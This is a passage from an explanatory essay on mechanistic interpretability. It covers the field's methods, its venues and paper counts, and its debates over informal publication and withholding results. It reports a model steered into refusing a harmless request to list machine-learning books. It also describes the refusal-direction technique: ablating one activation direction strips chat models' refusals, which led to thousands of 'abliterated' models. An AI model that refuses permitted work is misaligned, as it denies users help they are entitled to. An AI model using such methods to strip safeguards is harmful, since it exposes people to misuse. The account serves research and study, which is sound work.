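# Informal publication, fast growth and training programs in mechanistic interpretability

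## What the field studies and the ways its work is published

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behavior by the computations inside it. Nobody designs those computations. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the network does its job well, and its developers can use it without knowing what procedure it follows. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares working out that procedure to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

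The name also refers to the community that grew around this aim. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), its members came from outside language research, or from outside machine learning altogether, and many joined because of arguments that language models could endanger humanity. At first they had little contact with natural language processing (NLP) interpretability, the older academic research on the internals of language models.

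*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from companies, nonprofits and universities, lists the field's goals, which include monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous behavior and predicting what a model will do in untested situations. The review divides the work into three steps: break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis.

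### The induction head

One small mechanism, the induction head, introduces most of the field's vocabulary. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Most language models are transformers, networks built in layers that contain attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another's. Given the sequence A B A B, where the letters stand for any tokens, a model with an induction head predicts A because A followed the earlier B. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defined these heads by their behavior on repeated sequences of random tokens, where phrases memorized in training don't help.

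The four tokens occupy positions 1 to 4, from left to right. A head in an early layer records at each position which token came just before it, so position 3, which holds A, now also carries the information "B came before". A head in a later layer, called the induction head, compares position 4, which holds B, with the earlier positions. It attends to the one marked "B came before" and copies the token there, which raises the probability of A as the next token. A single layer is not enough, because a head sets its attention by comparing two positions, and position 3 has no information about the preceding token until the early head has acted. Two layers are enough. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a model with only two attention heads, one per layer, that learned the mechanism on an artificial matching task.

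The two heads form a circuit, a set of connected parts that carries out one behavior. "B came before" is a feature, a property of the input that the network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations (the values it computes while processing a text). Researchers have not settled on an exact definition of a feature. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) require that a feature cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors, but they concede that the notion is "central yet elusive".

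This explanation of the model still needs to be tested. Activation patching means copying internal values from one run of a model into another to see which parts cause a behavior. Here the second run could use the row A C A B, where the induction head has no earlier B to match with the final one. The researcher copies the early head's output at position 3 of the first run into position 3 of the second. If the explanation is right, the probability of A should rise even though the second run's text is unchanged.

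Ablation is a cruder method, in which the researcher disables a head and observes what gets worse. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 such ablations in a study of 34 transformers. In small models, disabling the induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning, which they defined as the improvement in a model's predictions between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports a more selective test on Llama-3-8B, a much larger model. Blocking only the induction pattern of attention in 1% of the induction heads hurt performance about as much as removing heads entirely.

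A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a property off a model's internal values. For example, a researcher could record the values at thousands of positions and train a probe to identify the preceding token. If the probe succeeds, the values contain that information, but later layers may not use it. Sharkey and colleagues therefore warn that probes detect correlations.

A probe requires the researcher to name a property in advance, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite the model's internal values as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary, which it also learns in training. Researchers hope that each item will be a feature, and that one of them may be "B came before". They wanted such a tool because single neurons are poor units of analysis. Bereska and Gavves give the example of a neuron that responds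 to pictures of cats and to pictures of cars. A common explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that networks store more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that SAE results, like probe results, still need causal tests, which take a lot of resources.

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models but only correlational for large models. They published the indirect evidence anyway, writing that they wanted to establish a norm of reporting such evidence before it was conclusive. Later work, such as *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), compares induction heads with a rival mechanism.

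### How a result becomes public

The induction-head paper appeared on March 8, 2022, on a website of Anthropic, the AI company that employed its authors. In September it went onto arXiv, a public server for preprints, which are papers posted before peer review or without it. The same result can therefore be published in several ways, each with different checks.

Colleagues and outsiders chosen by the authors read a laboratory's web article before it is published. Elhage and colleagues thank five named researchers for detailed feedback and some two dozen more people for comments, conversations or support. After publication the laboratory controls the page, so corrections depend on its willingness to make them. Anthropic has made some in public. When the team found a bug in its software, it printed the faulty diagram beside the corrected one and explained that the model's heads interacted more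 than the article had suggested. Olsson and colleagues reworded part of their definition of an induction head six months after publication and recorded the change in a log. The new wording fits the mechanism less well than the old, because it has the head attending to tokens that came before an earlier copy of the current token, while the paper's own account has it attending to the token that came after. Olsson and colleagues also invited outside researchers to comment and printed the replies under the article.

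Forum posts go mainly to two linked sites, the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, where readers vote on AI safety research and criticize it in comments. According to the sites' *welcome and faq*, everything on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong, and Alignment Forum members can promote LessWrong posts and comments to the Alignment Forum. Membership of the Alignment Forum is restricted. On LessWrong, moderators screen what new users submit. *lw team is adjusting moderation policy* compares a first post to an admissions essay and says that on busy days there is little time for each one. Moderators can stop a post from going live, but refused items stay visible in a *Rejected Content Section* so that others can catch the moderators' mistakes. Moderators screen for clarity and general quality, and none of them is assigned to check experiments. Scrutiny comes after publication, from readers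 who choose to comment, and the author decides whether to revise.

Informal publication consists of laboratory articles, forum posts and research notes made public without outside peer review. Preprints are similar, because arXiv screens submissions for subject and form but does not referee them. Authors correct a preprint by posting a new version.

Workshops, which are one-day meetings attached to large conferences, do review submissions. The first ICML Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, in 2024, used double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers do not know each other's names. Reviewers judged originality, technical strength and relevance, but were not required to read appendices, which contain much of the experimental detail. The workshop was non-archival, so acceptance did not count as formal publication and authors could submit the same paper elsewhere. BlackboxNLP, the main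 workshop of the NLP interpretability tradition, accepts both archival and non-archival submissions. Its full papers go through double-blind review and appear in permanent proceedings, while its two-page abstracts do not go through that review.

Conference and journal papers face the most formal check. ICML, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, reviews every main-conference paper double-blind. Reviewers at such venues read the manuscript but generally do not rerun its code. Once a paper is in the proceedings, only the authors or the publisher can correct it, and other researchers usually respond with a paper of their own. The online journal Distill used a more open process. An editor and outside reviewers assessed each submission, the journal made the reviews of published articles public, and readers could raise problems after publication. If an author ignored a serious problem,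 the journal could display it in the article's margin.

### Reproduction and replication

A reproduction reruns a study's original code on its original data to check whether it gives the reported numbers. A replication tests the claim again with new code, new data or another model. A reproduction would not have caught Anthropic's software bug, because rerunning the original code would have produced the same wrong diagram. Finding the error required re-examining the mathematics.

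The two outside replies under the induction-head paper are replications. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory, reported that his group had found induction heads in its own two-layer models. The group replaced the heads' real attention with idealized versions and measured how much of the performance lost by removing a head this restored. For the early head, using the rule "attend to the previous token" recovered 99%. A simple rule for the induction head recovered about 65%, and a rule that also matched longer patterns added 10 points. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student in Amsterdam, applied the paper's definition to the public models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo and found candidate heads in both. These replies support the narrow claim that the heads exist and work roughly as described, but provide no evidence for or against the broad claim about in-context learning in large models.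 The paper's team had picked the respondents from among people already studying induction heads.

### From the Circuits thread to 2026

In March 2020 Distill opened its Circuits thread, a series of short articles in which researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere studied the internal workings of an image-recognition network with about 10,000 neurons. The opening article, *Zoom In* (2020), presented the thread as an experimental format whose contents readers should treat as "early stage exploratory research". The checks were already looser than for the journal's ordinary articles, since existing contributors decided which new articles to admit and an uninvolved editor settled disagreements.

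The journal *Distill* stopped taking submissions in July 2021. Its volunteer editors were burnt out, and they argued in a farewell note that most papers would be better self-published (Distill, 2021). Chris Olah, who coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", was one of the note's four drafters. That December, his team at Anthropic posted the framework article by Elhage and colleagues on its own site, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*. The site has since published long papers, informal notes and collections of small updates.

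Over the next two years, people outside the large laboratories posted a lot of work on the forums. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that until mid-2023 most research from the community appeared on blogs and forums, in chat groups or at invitation-only workshops, though they give no count. Newcomers could enter the field through structured training programs. MATS is a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors for about three months, with optional extensions. ARENA is a four-to-five-week course in London that teaches the engineering skills used in AI safety research.

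The first ICML workshop on mechanistic interpretability met in Vienna on July 27, 2024, with 93 accepted papers. Its Alignment Forum announcement, *mechanistic interpretability workshop happening at icml 2024*, called it a lagging indicator of the field's growing academic legitimacy. A second workshop, at NeurIPS in 2025, drew more than 600 people, according to *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for a third at ICML 2026. They built the third workshop's program around a debate between "pragmatic" and "ambitious" approaches. Its call for papers, in *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, welcomed both unpublished work and papers already accepted by the main conference.

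By 2026, the field had both refereed and informal venues, and concerns about its findings had appeared in both. That year, BlackboxNLP added a special track for repeating established results. Its organizers cited evidence that popular methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, and noted that studies that check earlier results are hard to publish. In 2021, Distill's editors had granted that journal review can protect against results that do not reproduce, but they doubted that it was the most effective protection or that its benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The organizers of the 2024 workshop attributed much of the field's rapid growth to beginner-friendly tutorials and free software. It remains in dispute whether the field's speed and openness to newcomers have made its results less reliable.

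## How much of the work appeared outside peer review

Part of the field's early output left no public record, so nobody can say exactly how large it was. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that informal channels dominated until mid-2023, but this is a historical judgment rather than a count. They write that findings rarely reached even arXiv before then, and that some people in the alignment community argued against publishing at all because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI capabilities. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, also write that most early research appeared on blogs and forums, but their history of the period cites Saphra and Wiegreffe, so it is weak as independent confirmation.

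Academic papers are easier to count. The available figures show when the field's work began to appear in peer-reviewed venues, but each figure depends heavily on where the researchers searched and which terms they used.

### Database searches

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched the Web of Science, a subscription index of journals and conference proceedings, for the exact phrase "mechanistic interpretability". They found 3 publications from 2022, 9 from 2023 and 23 from 2024. The phrase "explainable artificial intelligence", the name of a much broader field, returned 934, 1,274 and 1,963 for the same years.

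The figure for 2022 is far too low as a measure of how much research people were doing. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite four articles from that year by Anthropic's team alone, including the induction-head study. Databases of this kind draw their records from journals and proceedings, so they omit forum posts and laboratories' web pages. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka call this problem "exclusion". It also affects academic papers, because many researchers who study the insides of networks don't use the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" or don't know it.

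They also met the opposite problem, which they call broadness. Biologists, physicists and engineers have long looked for mechanistic explanations, so a search can pick up their work too. Most results in PubMed, a medical database, had nothing to do with interpreting neural networks. One was a study that combined machine learning with mechanistic models of glioblastoma, a brain cancer. They therefore tried adding "machine learning" to the phrase for their main search, in the Scopus database. That search covered 2015 to 2025, included preprints, and showed notable growth from 2020 onwards. It still leaves out work that researchers posted only on a website.

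The counts depend heavily on the exact search terms. When the researchers searched the Web of Science for "mechanistic interpretation" together with "machine learning", the 23 publications for 2024 fell to five. They also report a total of only 24 results for "mechanistic interpretability" on April 17, 2025, although their yearly figures for 2022 to 2024 add up to 35. They don't explain the gap, but they date some of their other searches three weeks later. Because the numbers are so small, the upward trend is more reliable than the rate of growth.

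### Papers at the main conferences

In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) started from conferences rather than the databases. They collected 80,814 papers accepted to the main programs of five large conferences between 2017 and 2025. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS cover machine learning in general, ACL covers computational linguistics, and CVPR covers computer vision. Khanbayov and Kurban used software to pick out key phrases from each paper's title and, where available, the authors' keywords, then merged different wordings of the same topic under one label.

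The label "mechanistic interpretability" applied to 13 papers in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025, when the topic appeared at three of the five conferences. The count grew 3.7-fold from 2024 to 2025. Conference growth explains only a little of this, since the total number of accepted papers rose by about 38%. The topic's share of all papers rose from roughly 0.1% in 2023 to 0.2% in 2024 and 0.5% in 2025.

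For 2024, five conferences alone yielded more papers than the whole Web of Science search, so that search evidently missed refereed work as well as blog posts. The conference count also has gaps. Khanbayov and Kurban left out workshops and the "Findings" track, a secondary outlet for accepted papers, and they warn that this may undercount young topics. They did not cover journals or EMNLP, which hosted BlackboxNLP in 2025. They also tracked "interpretability" as a separate topic, so a paper on circuits whose authors chose only that keyword could be missing from the 100.

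Relabeling has the opposite effect. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, researchers from the older NLP tradition increasingly call their work mechanistic, partly because the term attracts students and funding. A linguist's study of probes might not have counted in 2021 but might count in 2025, with no change of method or venue. The rise from 13 to 100 therefore includes at least two groups: people who used to post on forums and now submit to conferences, and people who always submitted to conferences and now use the new name. Keywords alone cannot separate them. Saphra and Wiegreffe instead sorted papers by whether the lead authors had entered the field through the mechanistic interpretability and alignment communities or had close ties to computational linguistics. No published count appears to apply that rule to the conference papers of 2025.

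Khanbayov and Kurban suggest, in a loose extrapolation, that the topic could reach 300 to 500 papers a year by 2027. In a test on earlier years, their rule for spotting topics about to surge flagged 71 topics, 19 of which later at least tripled.

### Workshop submissions and acceptances

Workshop submissions were more numerous and grew faster. Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee (2026), who ran the 2026 program, report in *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* that the workshop received 143 submissions at ICML 2024, 320 at NeurIPS 2025 and 801 at ICML 2026, only seven months later.

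The ICML Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop accepted 93 papers in 2024, about 65% of its submissions. Khanbayov and Kurban found fewer than a third as many in the main programs of all five conferences that year. Much of the field's move toward peer review therefore began at a workshop, where review is lighter than in a conference's main program.

In 2025, BlackboxNLP, the older workshop, received less than a third as many submissions as the NeurIPS workshop. It received 99, from which the organizers accepted 28 full papers and 26 extended abstracts, according to the preface to the BlackboxNLP (2025) proceedings.

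| What the figures count | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web of Science publications with the exact phrase (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka) | 3 | 9 | 23 | – | – |
| Main-program papers at five conferences (Khanbayov and Kurban) | – | 13 | 27 | 100 | – |
| Submissions to the mechanistic interpretability workshops (Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee) | – | – | 143 | 320 | 801 |
| Submissions to BlackboxNLP | – | – | – | 99 | – |

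Adding the rows would count some papers twice, and changes in the workshops' rules have increased the overlap. In 2024 the organizers refused papers that a refereed conference or journal had already accepted. By 2026 the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop welcomed papers already accepted at ICML and papers under review at NeurIPS. The same study could therefore appear in the workshop figures for July and in a conference's proceedings in December.

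Research also grew less than the 801 submissions suggest. Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee read hundreds of the abstracts and often could not tell, after three readings, what a paper was claiming. They ran every submission through Pangram, a program that estimates from a text's style whether AI wrote it, and found more AI-generated writing than in earlier editions. Single-author papers rose from 9% of submissions in 2024 (about 13 papers) to 24% in 2026 (roughly 200). These papers read as more AI-generated than average, as did those by people who were first author on several submissions, one of whom sent in six. Pangram assesses only the writing, so a high score does not mean that AI did the experiments or that the result is wrong. The chairs also attributed part of the increase to the natural growth of a young field, and they did not try to separate the causes.

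Selection removed some of this material. The chairs rejected 59 submissions before review for incomprehensible abstracts or badly fabricated references. More than 90% of the papers they chose as spotlights had less than a quarter of their text flagged. The venue had room for about 200 posters, so other papers that met the workshop's standard became virtual posters. The reviews had also changed. Almost all of them read as human-written in 2024, but by 2026 half contained at least one flagged passage, and Pangram flagged 17% in full. The chairs found 24 heavily AI-generated papers that had both a review that read as human-written and one that read as AI-generated. The reviews that read as AI-generated gave scores 1.38 points higher on average. The peer-reviewed papers in the 2026 figures therefore went through a less uniform check than those in the 2024 figures.

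### What moved to conferences and what stayed on laboratory sites

None of these counts includes forum posts or laboratory articles. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's list of eleven milestones in the field's development, dated 2020 to 2023, is a small sample that gives a rough idea of how much these posts and articles mattered. Here, a milestone counts as informal if its authors first released it as a web article or forum post and never published it through ordinary conference or journal review. Preprints do not count as informal.

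Four of the eleven works appeared outside peer review, counting one borderline case. Anthropic's team published two of them, a 2021 framework for transformers and a 2022 study of superposition in toy models. The third is a 2022 forum report by Lee Sharkey and two colleagues on recovering known features with a sparse autoencoder. The fourth, *Zoom In*, is the borderline case because it appeared in a journal, but under the looser checks of the Circuits thread.

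All four are among the seven milestones from 2020 to 2022. Of the other three, two came from academic researchers who were applying causal methods to language models before the new community turned to language. The third, a Redwood Research study of a circuit in the small language model GPT-2, was the community's only milestone from those years to go through ordinary review, and it appeared at ICLR in 2023. The four milestones dated 2023 are all papers or preprints.

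This fits when Saphra and Wiegreffe say the change happened, but eleven items chosen by two academics are not enough to estimate a percentage for the whole field. The list also omits the large sparse-autoencoder study that Anthropic posted on its own site in 2023, which Saphra and Wiegreffe credit with inspiring a flurry of further work. Including it would give 2023 an informal milestone too.

Work on sparse autoencoders appeared both in and outside peer-reviewed venues. Sharkey reported on the method in a forum post and later co-wrote a paper that took it up, which appeared at ICLR in 2024. Anthropic's study of the same method remained a web article. Outside the company, researchers increasingly sent finished studies to conferences, mostly general machine-learning ones. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that specialized NLP venues had not seen the same shift, and that ACL's former policy on preprints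 had been one deterrent. The 2024 ICML Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop also invited negative results, software, coding tutorials and clearer explanations of known ideas, which had mostly appeared on forums and personal sites.

Anthropic's long articles are the clearest example of influential research that stayed on a laboratory's site, and their influence is greater than their number suggests. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that the company's work often sets the community's focus. The follow-up work they cite on sparse autoencoders includes a paper from the 2024 ICML workshop and a tweet by Nora Belrose, of the research group EleutherAI, announcing the release of sparse autoencoders for every layer of Llama 3 8B. Other researchers could download and build on those autoencoders immediately, but a count of papers would include the release only if someone later wrote a paper about it.

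## The case for publishing quickly and informally

Running a journal led Distill's editors to make a detailed argument for publishing without one. They had originally wanted to improve articles rather than reduce peer review. The launch announcement, Y Combinator's *Distill an interactive visual journal for machine learning research*, described academic journals as stuck in the early 1900s and promised articles in which readers could change the models. Distill's home page had a diagram that a PDF could not reproduce, in which a network's attention shifted as the reader moved the cursor over it.

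Distill's editors assumed that institutions didn't see such articles as real publications and that a journal would fix this, but by 2021 the team no longer believed it. They wrote that open-minded institutions took a good article seriously wherever it appeared, and that conservative ones remained unmoved. Authors held back because an interactive article takes a lot of effort and an unusual mix of scientific and design skill. Editors had spent more than 50 hours on some early submissions, and then had to accept or reject work by people they had been helping. When editors published their own articles, critics accused the journal of promoting them.

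Their alternative was self-publication, which is fast and lets authors choose the format. They argued that authors who ask colleagues for comments before posting want the answers soon and can organize the process themselves, while journal reviewers are overworked and have no such reason to hurry. The editors also said that the audience for most papers is a handful of researchers, the same people a journal would ask to review them. They thought review would do more good if it focused on controversial and important papers. In their experience with discussion articles, reviewers worked far harder when they felt that a paper mattered and that others would see their criticism as a contribution.

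Informal publication works best for authors who already have colleagues to ask for feedback. The editors acknowledged that journal review can give junior researchers feedback they may not get elsewhere, and that double-blind review may make decisions fairer, but they doubted that journals did either job well. Interactive figures also mostly benefit groups with enough staff to make them, such as Anthropic's.

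Forums attract newcomers because a post can reach the people who hire. Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, call publishing the most obvious way for an unknown person to get an organization's attention. They also expect it to improve the work, since people who know they will publish take more care to explain their findings and make them robust. But they warn that even a good blog post usually doesn't count as research in traditional academia, where a paper has to be at least on arXiv. A forum post can therefore start a career in AI safety more easily than in academia.

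### Anthropic's lab-meeting notes

Some results are too small or too uncertain for a paper. Anthropic's interpretability team releases many such results in periodic collections. In the April 2024 issue of *Circuits Updates*, the researchers ask readers to treat the results like a colleague's brief remarks at a lab meeting rather than a finished paper. Some notes describe early work they expected to publish on within months, while others make minor points they thought they would probably never turn into a paper.

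One note gives the team's current recipe for training sparse autoencoders (SAEs). To keep the number of active features small, training penalizes how strongly they activate. But an SAE can lower this penalty without changing its output by shrinking a feature's activation and lengthening its direction by the same factor. In 2023 the team prevented this by fixing every direction at length one. The new recipe lets the lengths vary and, in the penalty, multiplies each activation by the length of its direction. The researchers believed this was their most important change. With the full recipe, less than 1% of the features were "dead", meaning they had not activated over 10 million samples. The old setup had often produced many dead or nearly identical ones when the dictionary of features was large.

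The same note includes warnings that authors tend to cut from papers. The team had not tested every decision separately, so some steps might be unnecessary. It had worked only on lowering the training loss, though it knew that a low loss was not the real goal. It also reported that two tricks for handling dead features, resampling and "ghost grads", had not lowered the loss, which could save another group a few weeks. Elsewhere in the issue, four of the researchers propose a new training objective, report that its features looked about as good as the usual ones in a brief test, and invite outsiders to develop the idea because they might not return to it for months. Larger negative results have also been published informally, including those a Google DeepMind team posted on sparse autoencoders in March 2025.

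Readers can easily miss the warning, because it appears only once, at the top of a page with many separate notes, and a citation normally gives only the names, title and year. The website's index helps a little, since Anthropic describes some entries there as "a preliminary note" or "a collection of small updates", but it labels only two long articles, from 2021 and 2022, as a "paper". A reader who wants to know how confident the team was in a later article has to open it.

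### One result from forum post to conference

On April 27, 2024, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues posted *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, which came out of a MATS project, on the Alignment Forum. They had set out to find the circuit that makes chat models refuse harmful requests, but found only its rough outlines and learned little from them. They then tried a simpler method. They ran a model on harmful and on harmless instructions, averaged its activations at the last token for each set, and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction in the model's activations.

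When they removed this direction at every layer and token, the models largely stopped refusing. When they added it at one layer, the models refused harmless requests, and one declined to list five books about machine learning, saying it would be unethical. They tested removal on 100 harmful instructions and addition on 128 harmless ones, in models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. They called the post a preview of a paper, labeled their sample outputs cherry-picked, and linked to a notebook where anyone could try the method. They made no claim about what the direction represents, which might be "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal, or nothing a person could interpret.

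The first correction came a day later, on April 28, when the group responded to a discussion in the comments by adding a section that separated their own contributions from what others had already shown. They credited a 2023 paper by Zou and colleagues with inducing refusals by adding a direction, but noted that it had not reported removing one to prevent them. On May 11, only two weeks after the post, a forum author published an application of the method to an agent built on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

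The preprint followed on June 17. In it, Arditi and colleagues reported the result for 13 models and added two analyses that the post had described as work in progress. They did a more rigorous evaluation and found that removing the direction had little effect on a model's other abilities. They also studied adversarial suffixes, strings of text that get a model to comply with a harmful request when added to it, and found that the suffixes work partly by suppressing the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues revised the preprint on July 15, presented a version at the first ICML Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, and revised the preprint again on October 30.

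Arditi and colleagues finally presented the work in the main program of NeurIPS in December 2024. In the abstract of that version, they also state that their edit to a model's weights is simpler and more efficient than fine-tuning, a comparison they had made in April only in a remark on ethics. The central claim stayed the same from April to December, and the title barely changed. Readers therefore had the main result more than seven months before the conference, and most of the supporting evidence about six months before it.

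Later studies changed researchers' understanding of refusal more than any of these steps did. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, a preprint from February 2025, reported that infinitely many directions can control refusal in the models it covered, and that these directions form a multi-dimensional cone. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 sets of prompts, including harmful requests, questions with missing information and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The directions differed a good deal, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. With the safety direction removed, the model still refused about 30% to 50% of the requests it should decline for reasons other than safety. Yet adding any of the directions raised refusals of harmful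 and harmless requests in nearly the same way. The original intervention therefore holds up well, but a single direction is too simple to explain refusal in general.

Later readers have remembered the claim better than its caveats. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, treats the single-direction result as "established" before listing the papers that complicated it. In one of those papers, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for recognizing harm and for refusing. The 2024 post had left open a similar possibility, but *Minionese* does not mention this. The forum format is only partly to blame. The post's summary stated the finding as flatly as the conference abstract did, and the doubt about what the direction represents came in a list of limitations near the end.

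### Whether comments correct results

Comments can correct a result only if someone outside the project examines it closely and the authors then revise it. In *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, the founder of a planned team for repeating AI safety experiments objects that it is unrealistic to expect such close examination, and often unrealistic to expect the revisions. Outsiders have little reason to repeat an experiment when the computing alone may cost thousands of dollars, and an author with 50 papers can hardly answer every critique and fix every flaw for years afterwards.

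The refusal post met both conditions in April 2024, but the problem was a missing citation, which a commenter who knows the literature can spot in minutes. Finding that refusal involves more than one direction took new experiments, which came out ten months later in a separate paper. Conference review did not settle that question either, since the NeurIPS version still has "a Single Direction" in its title.

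Even the correction about credit had limited reach. In a later review of the forum post, one of the project's supervisors says they often meet people who wrongly think the work introduced steering vectors, the general technique of adding a direction to change a model's behavior. The supervisor concedes that the group had "accidentally claimed some credit" for the broader idea that concepts are often single directions. The authors had revised the page within a day, but many people who know a result never see such revisions because they haven't read the page it came from.

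A reader of *Principles for Meta-Science* asked whether important findings attract scrutiny anyway once enough other work depends on them. The Distill editors similarly expect critics to work hard on papers that matter. The founder replied to the reader that it is better to check a result before other research builds on it. Late scrutiny can also be hard to interpret. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, by Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, describes two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behavior. A third study found that both were partly right but had used methods too different to compare.

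Even so, traditional review is not an adequate substitute, and the founder of the replication team also doubts that peer review is enough. Comments seem to work well for catching missing credit, unclear writing and mistakes visible on the page. They are much less dependable for errors that only a new experiment would show, and for posts that few experts read.

### The argument for withholding some results

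Publishing quickly can also help people who want to misuse a result. The refusal group had considered this and saw little new risk, because anyone could already remove a model's safeguards cheaply by fine-tuning it. The supervisor later admitted underestimating the demand. By the time of the review, the model-sharing site Hugging Face had about 5,000 models with "abliterated" in their names, a term for an adaptation of the group's technique, and three had more than 100,000 downloads each. The method was easier and cheaper than fine-tuning, and other people had written good tools and tutorials for it. The supervisor still thought that models without safeguards would have been available anyway, and that the effect on research mattered more.

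In 2023, Hobbhahn and Chan raised a different worry, that understanding neural networks would help people build more powerful ones. They knew of no attempt to make a network more interpretable that had also made it more capable. But two papers on improving models had cited Anthropic's induction-head study as a core motivation, and the researchers who wrote them had confirmed this. Better tools could also shorten each round of trial and error, for example by showing whether a network had learned a particular concept. Hobbhahn and Chan suspected that interpretability would become useful for safety and for capabilities at about the same rate. If so, it may have been harmless so far only because it didn't yet work very well.

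They recommended matching the audience to the risk. An insight with high potential for misuse would go first to a few trusted people in a private document, while a study that finds one more circuit could be published anywhere. In between, they ranked the forums, arXiv and conferences in order of increasing readership. Informal publication is the cautious choice in this scheme, because the forums probably have a larger share of readers who care about AI safety than any other public venue. The protection is weak, since a popular post can spread far beyond the forums and nobody can take it back.

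Several researchers replied in the post itself. Neel Nanda, who supervised the refusal project a year later, thought that what people researched mattered more than where they published it, and that most work too harmful to publish was probably not worth doing. He wanted a large field that included academics, and he opposed secrecy. Stephen Casper pointed out that many techniques for making networks more interpretable make them perform worse, which is a reason to publish them. Nate Soares would have preferred a large community that shared its findings only among its members and promised not to use them to advance capabilities.

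The disagreement continued in the comments on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*. One commenter argued that publishing had to help interpretability researchers more than capabilities researchers, because there were so few of them by comparison. Another admired Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* but thought publishing it had probably been quite harmful, because improving models seems easier than understanding them and far more people are working on improving them. A third quoted the forum writer 1a3orn, who thought that advocates of secrecy imagined interpretability as one big insight. 1a3orn compared it instead to a software library, which gets better because thousands of people use it, complain about it and fix it.

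The best-known test case is H3, a language-model design that drew on the induction-head research and helped prompt the post. In a later discussion, *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, Chan wrote that as far as he knew, no capability gain inspired by interpretability had lasted as models grew. He didn't conclude that everything was safe to publish, because so few improvements of any kind last that the record gives little information, and a single exception could matter a great deal. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits sustained study of attention with several fundamental improvements to models, which may be such exceptions. But much of that study was informal analysis, unlike the structured experiments typical of the field, so it is weak evidence about what publishing another circuit would do. Withholding results also makes mistakes harder to find, because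 only a trusted circle can check them.

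## The case that the field cut itself off from earlier research and outside review

Critics of mechanistic interpretability argue that its early writers knew too little about previous research. They say the readers who gave comments and invited feedback also knew too little to notice, and that outside reviewers would have pointed it out. Saphra and Wiegreffe make this case most fully. Both come from NLP interpretability research and took part in its earlier disputes, so they know the older literature well but are not neutral about who deserves credit.

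### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe start with the confusion over the word "mechanistic," which has four meanings. In the narrowest technical sense, research is mechanistic only if it identifies causes, showing how values inside the network help turn an input into an output. A looser technical sense covers any study of a network's activations or weights. In its two nontechnical senses, "mechanistic interpretability" means either whatever the newer community produces or all interpretability research, especially on language models, no matter who does it.

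These meanings lead to odd classifications. Nanda intended his December 2022 *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* to be "a canonical source" for the field's vocabulary. He avoided a strict definition and said the field felt distinct in its culture and research taste. He counted activation patching as mechanistic, but he didn't count the paper he credited with it, which used patching to find where a model stores facts. Jacob Andreas, who studies language models at MIT, wrote in 2024 that the label seemed to be mainly "a distinction of the authors' social network".

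The older community was made up of NLP researchers, who by 2016 were publishing focused studies of linguistic structure in neural networks, mostly in recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time. Many of these researchers struggled to find an audience at first. BlackboxNLP began in 2018 and soon became one of the most popular workshops at the computational linguistics conferences, and in 2020 ACL gave interpretability its own track in the main program. When Chris Olah's group moved from images to language in 2021, researchers had been relating models' behavior to layers, neurons and attention heads for about five years.

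Saphra and Wiegreffe call the split between NLP researchers and the newcomers a historical accident. The newcomers had developed their goals in computer vision and brought them to language without contacting the NLP researchers who already had similar goals. Many NLP researchers, in turn, didn't know that the newcomers' forums existed, and the newcomers may have mistaken their absence for lack of interest. Saphra and Wiegreffe conclude that the division leads to duplicated research, but they don't estimate how much, and the amount depends on the method.

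### Activation patching

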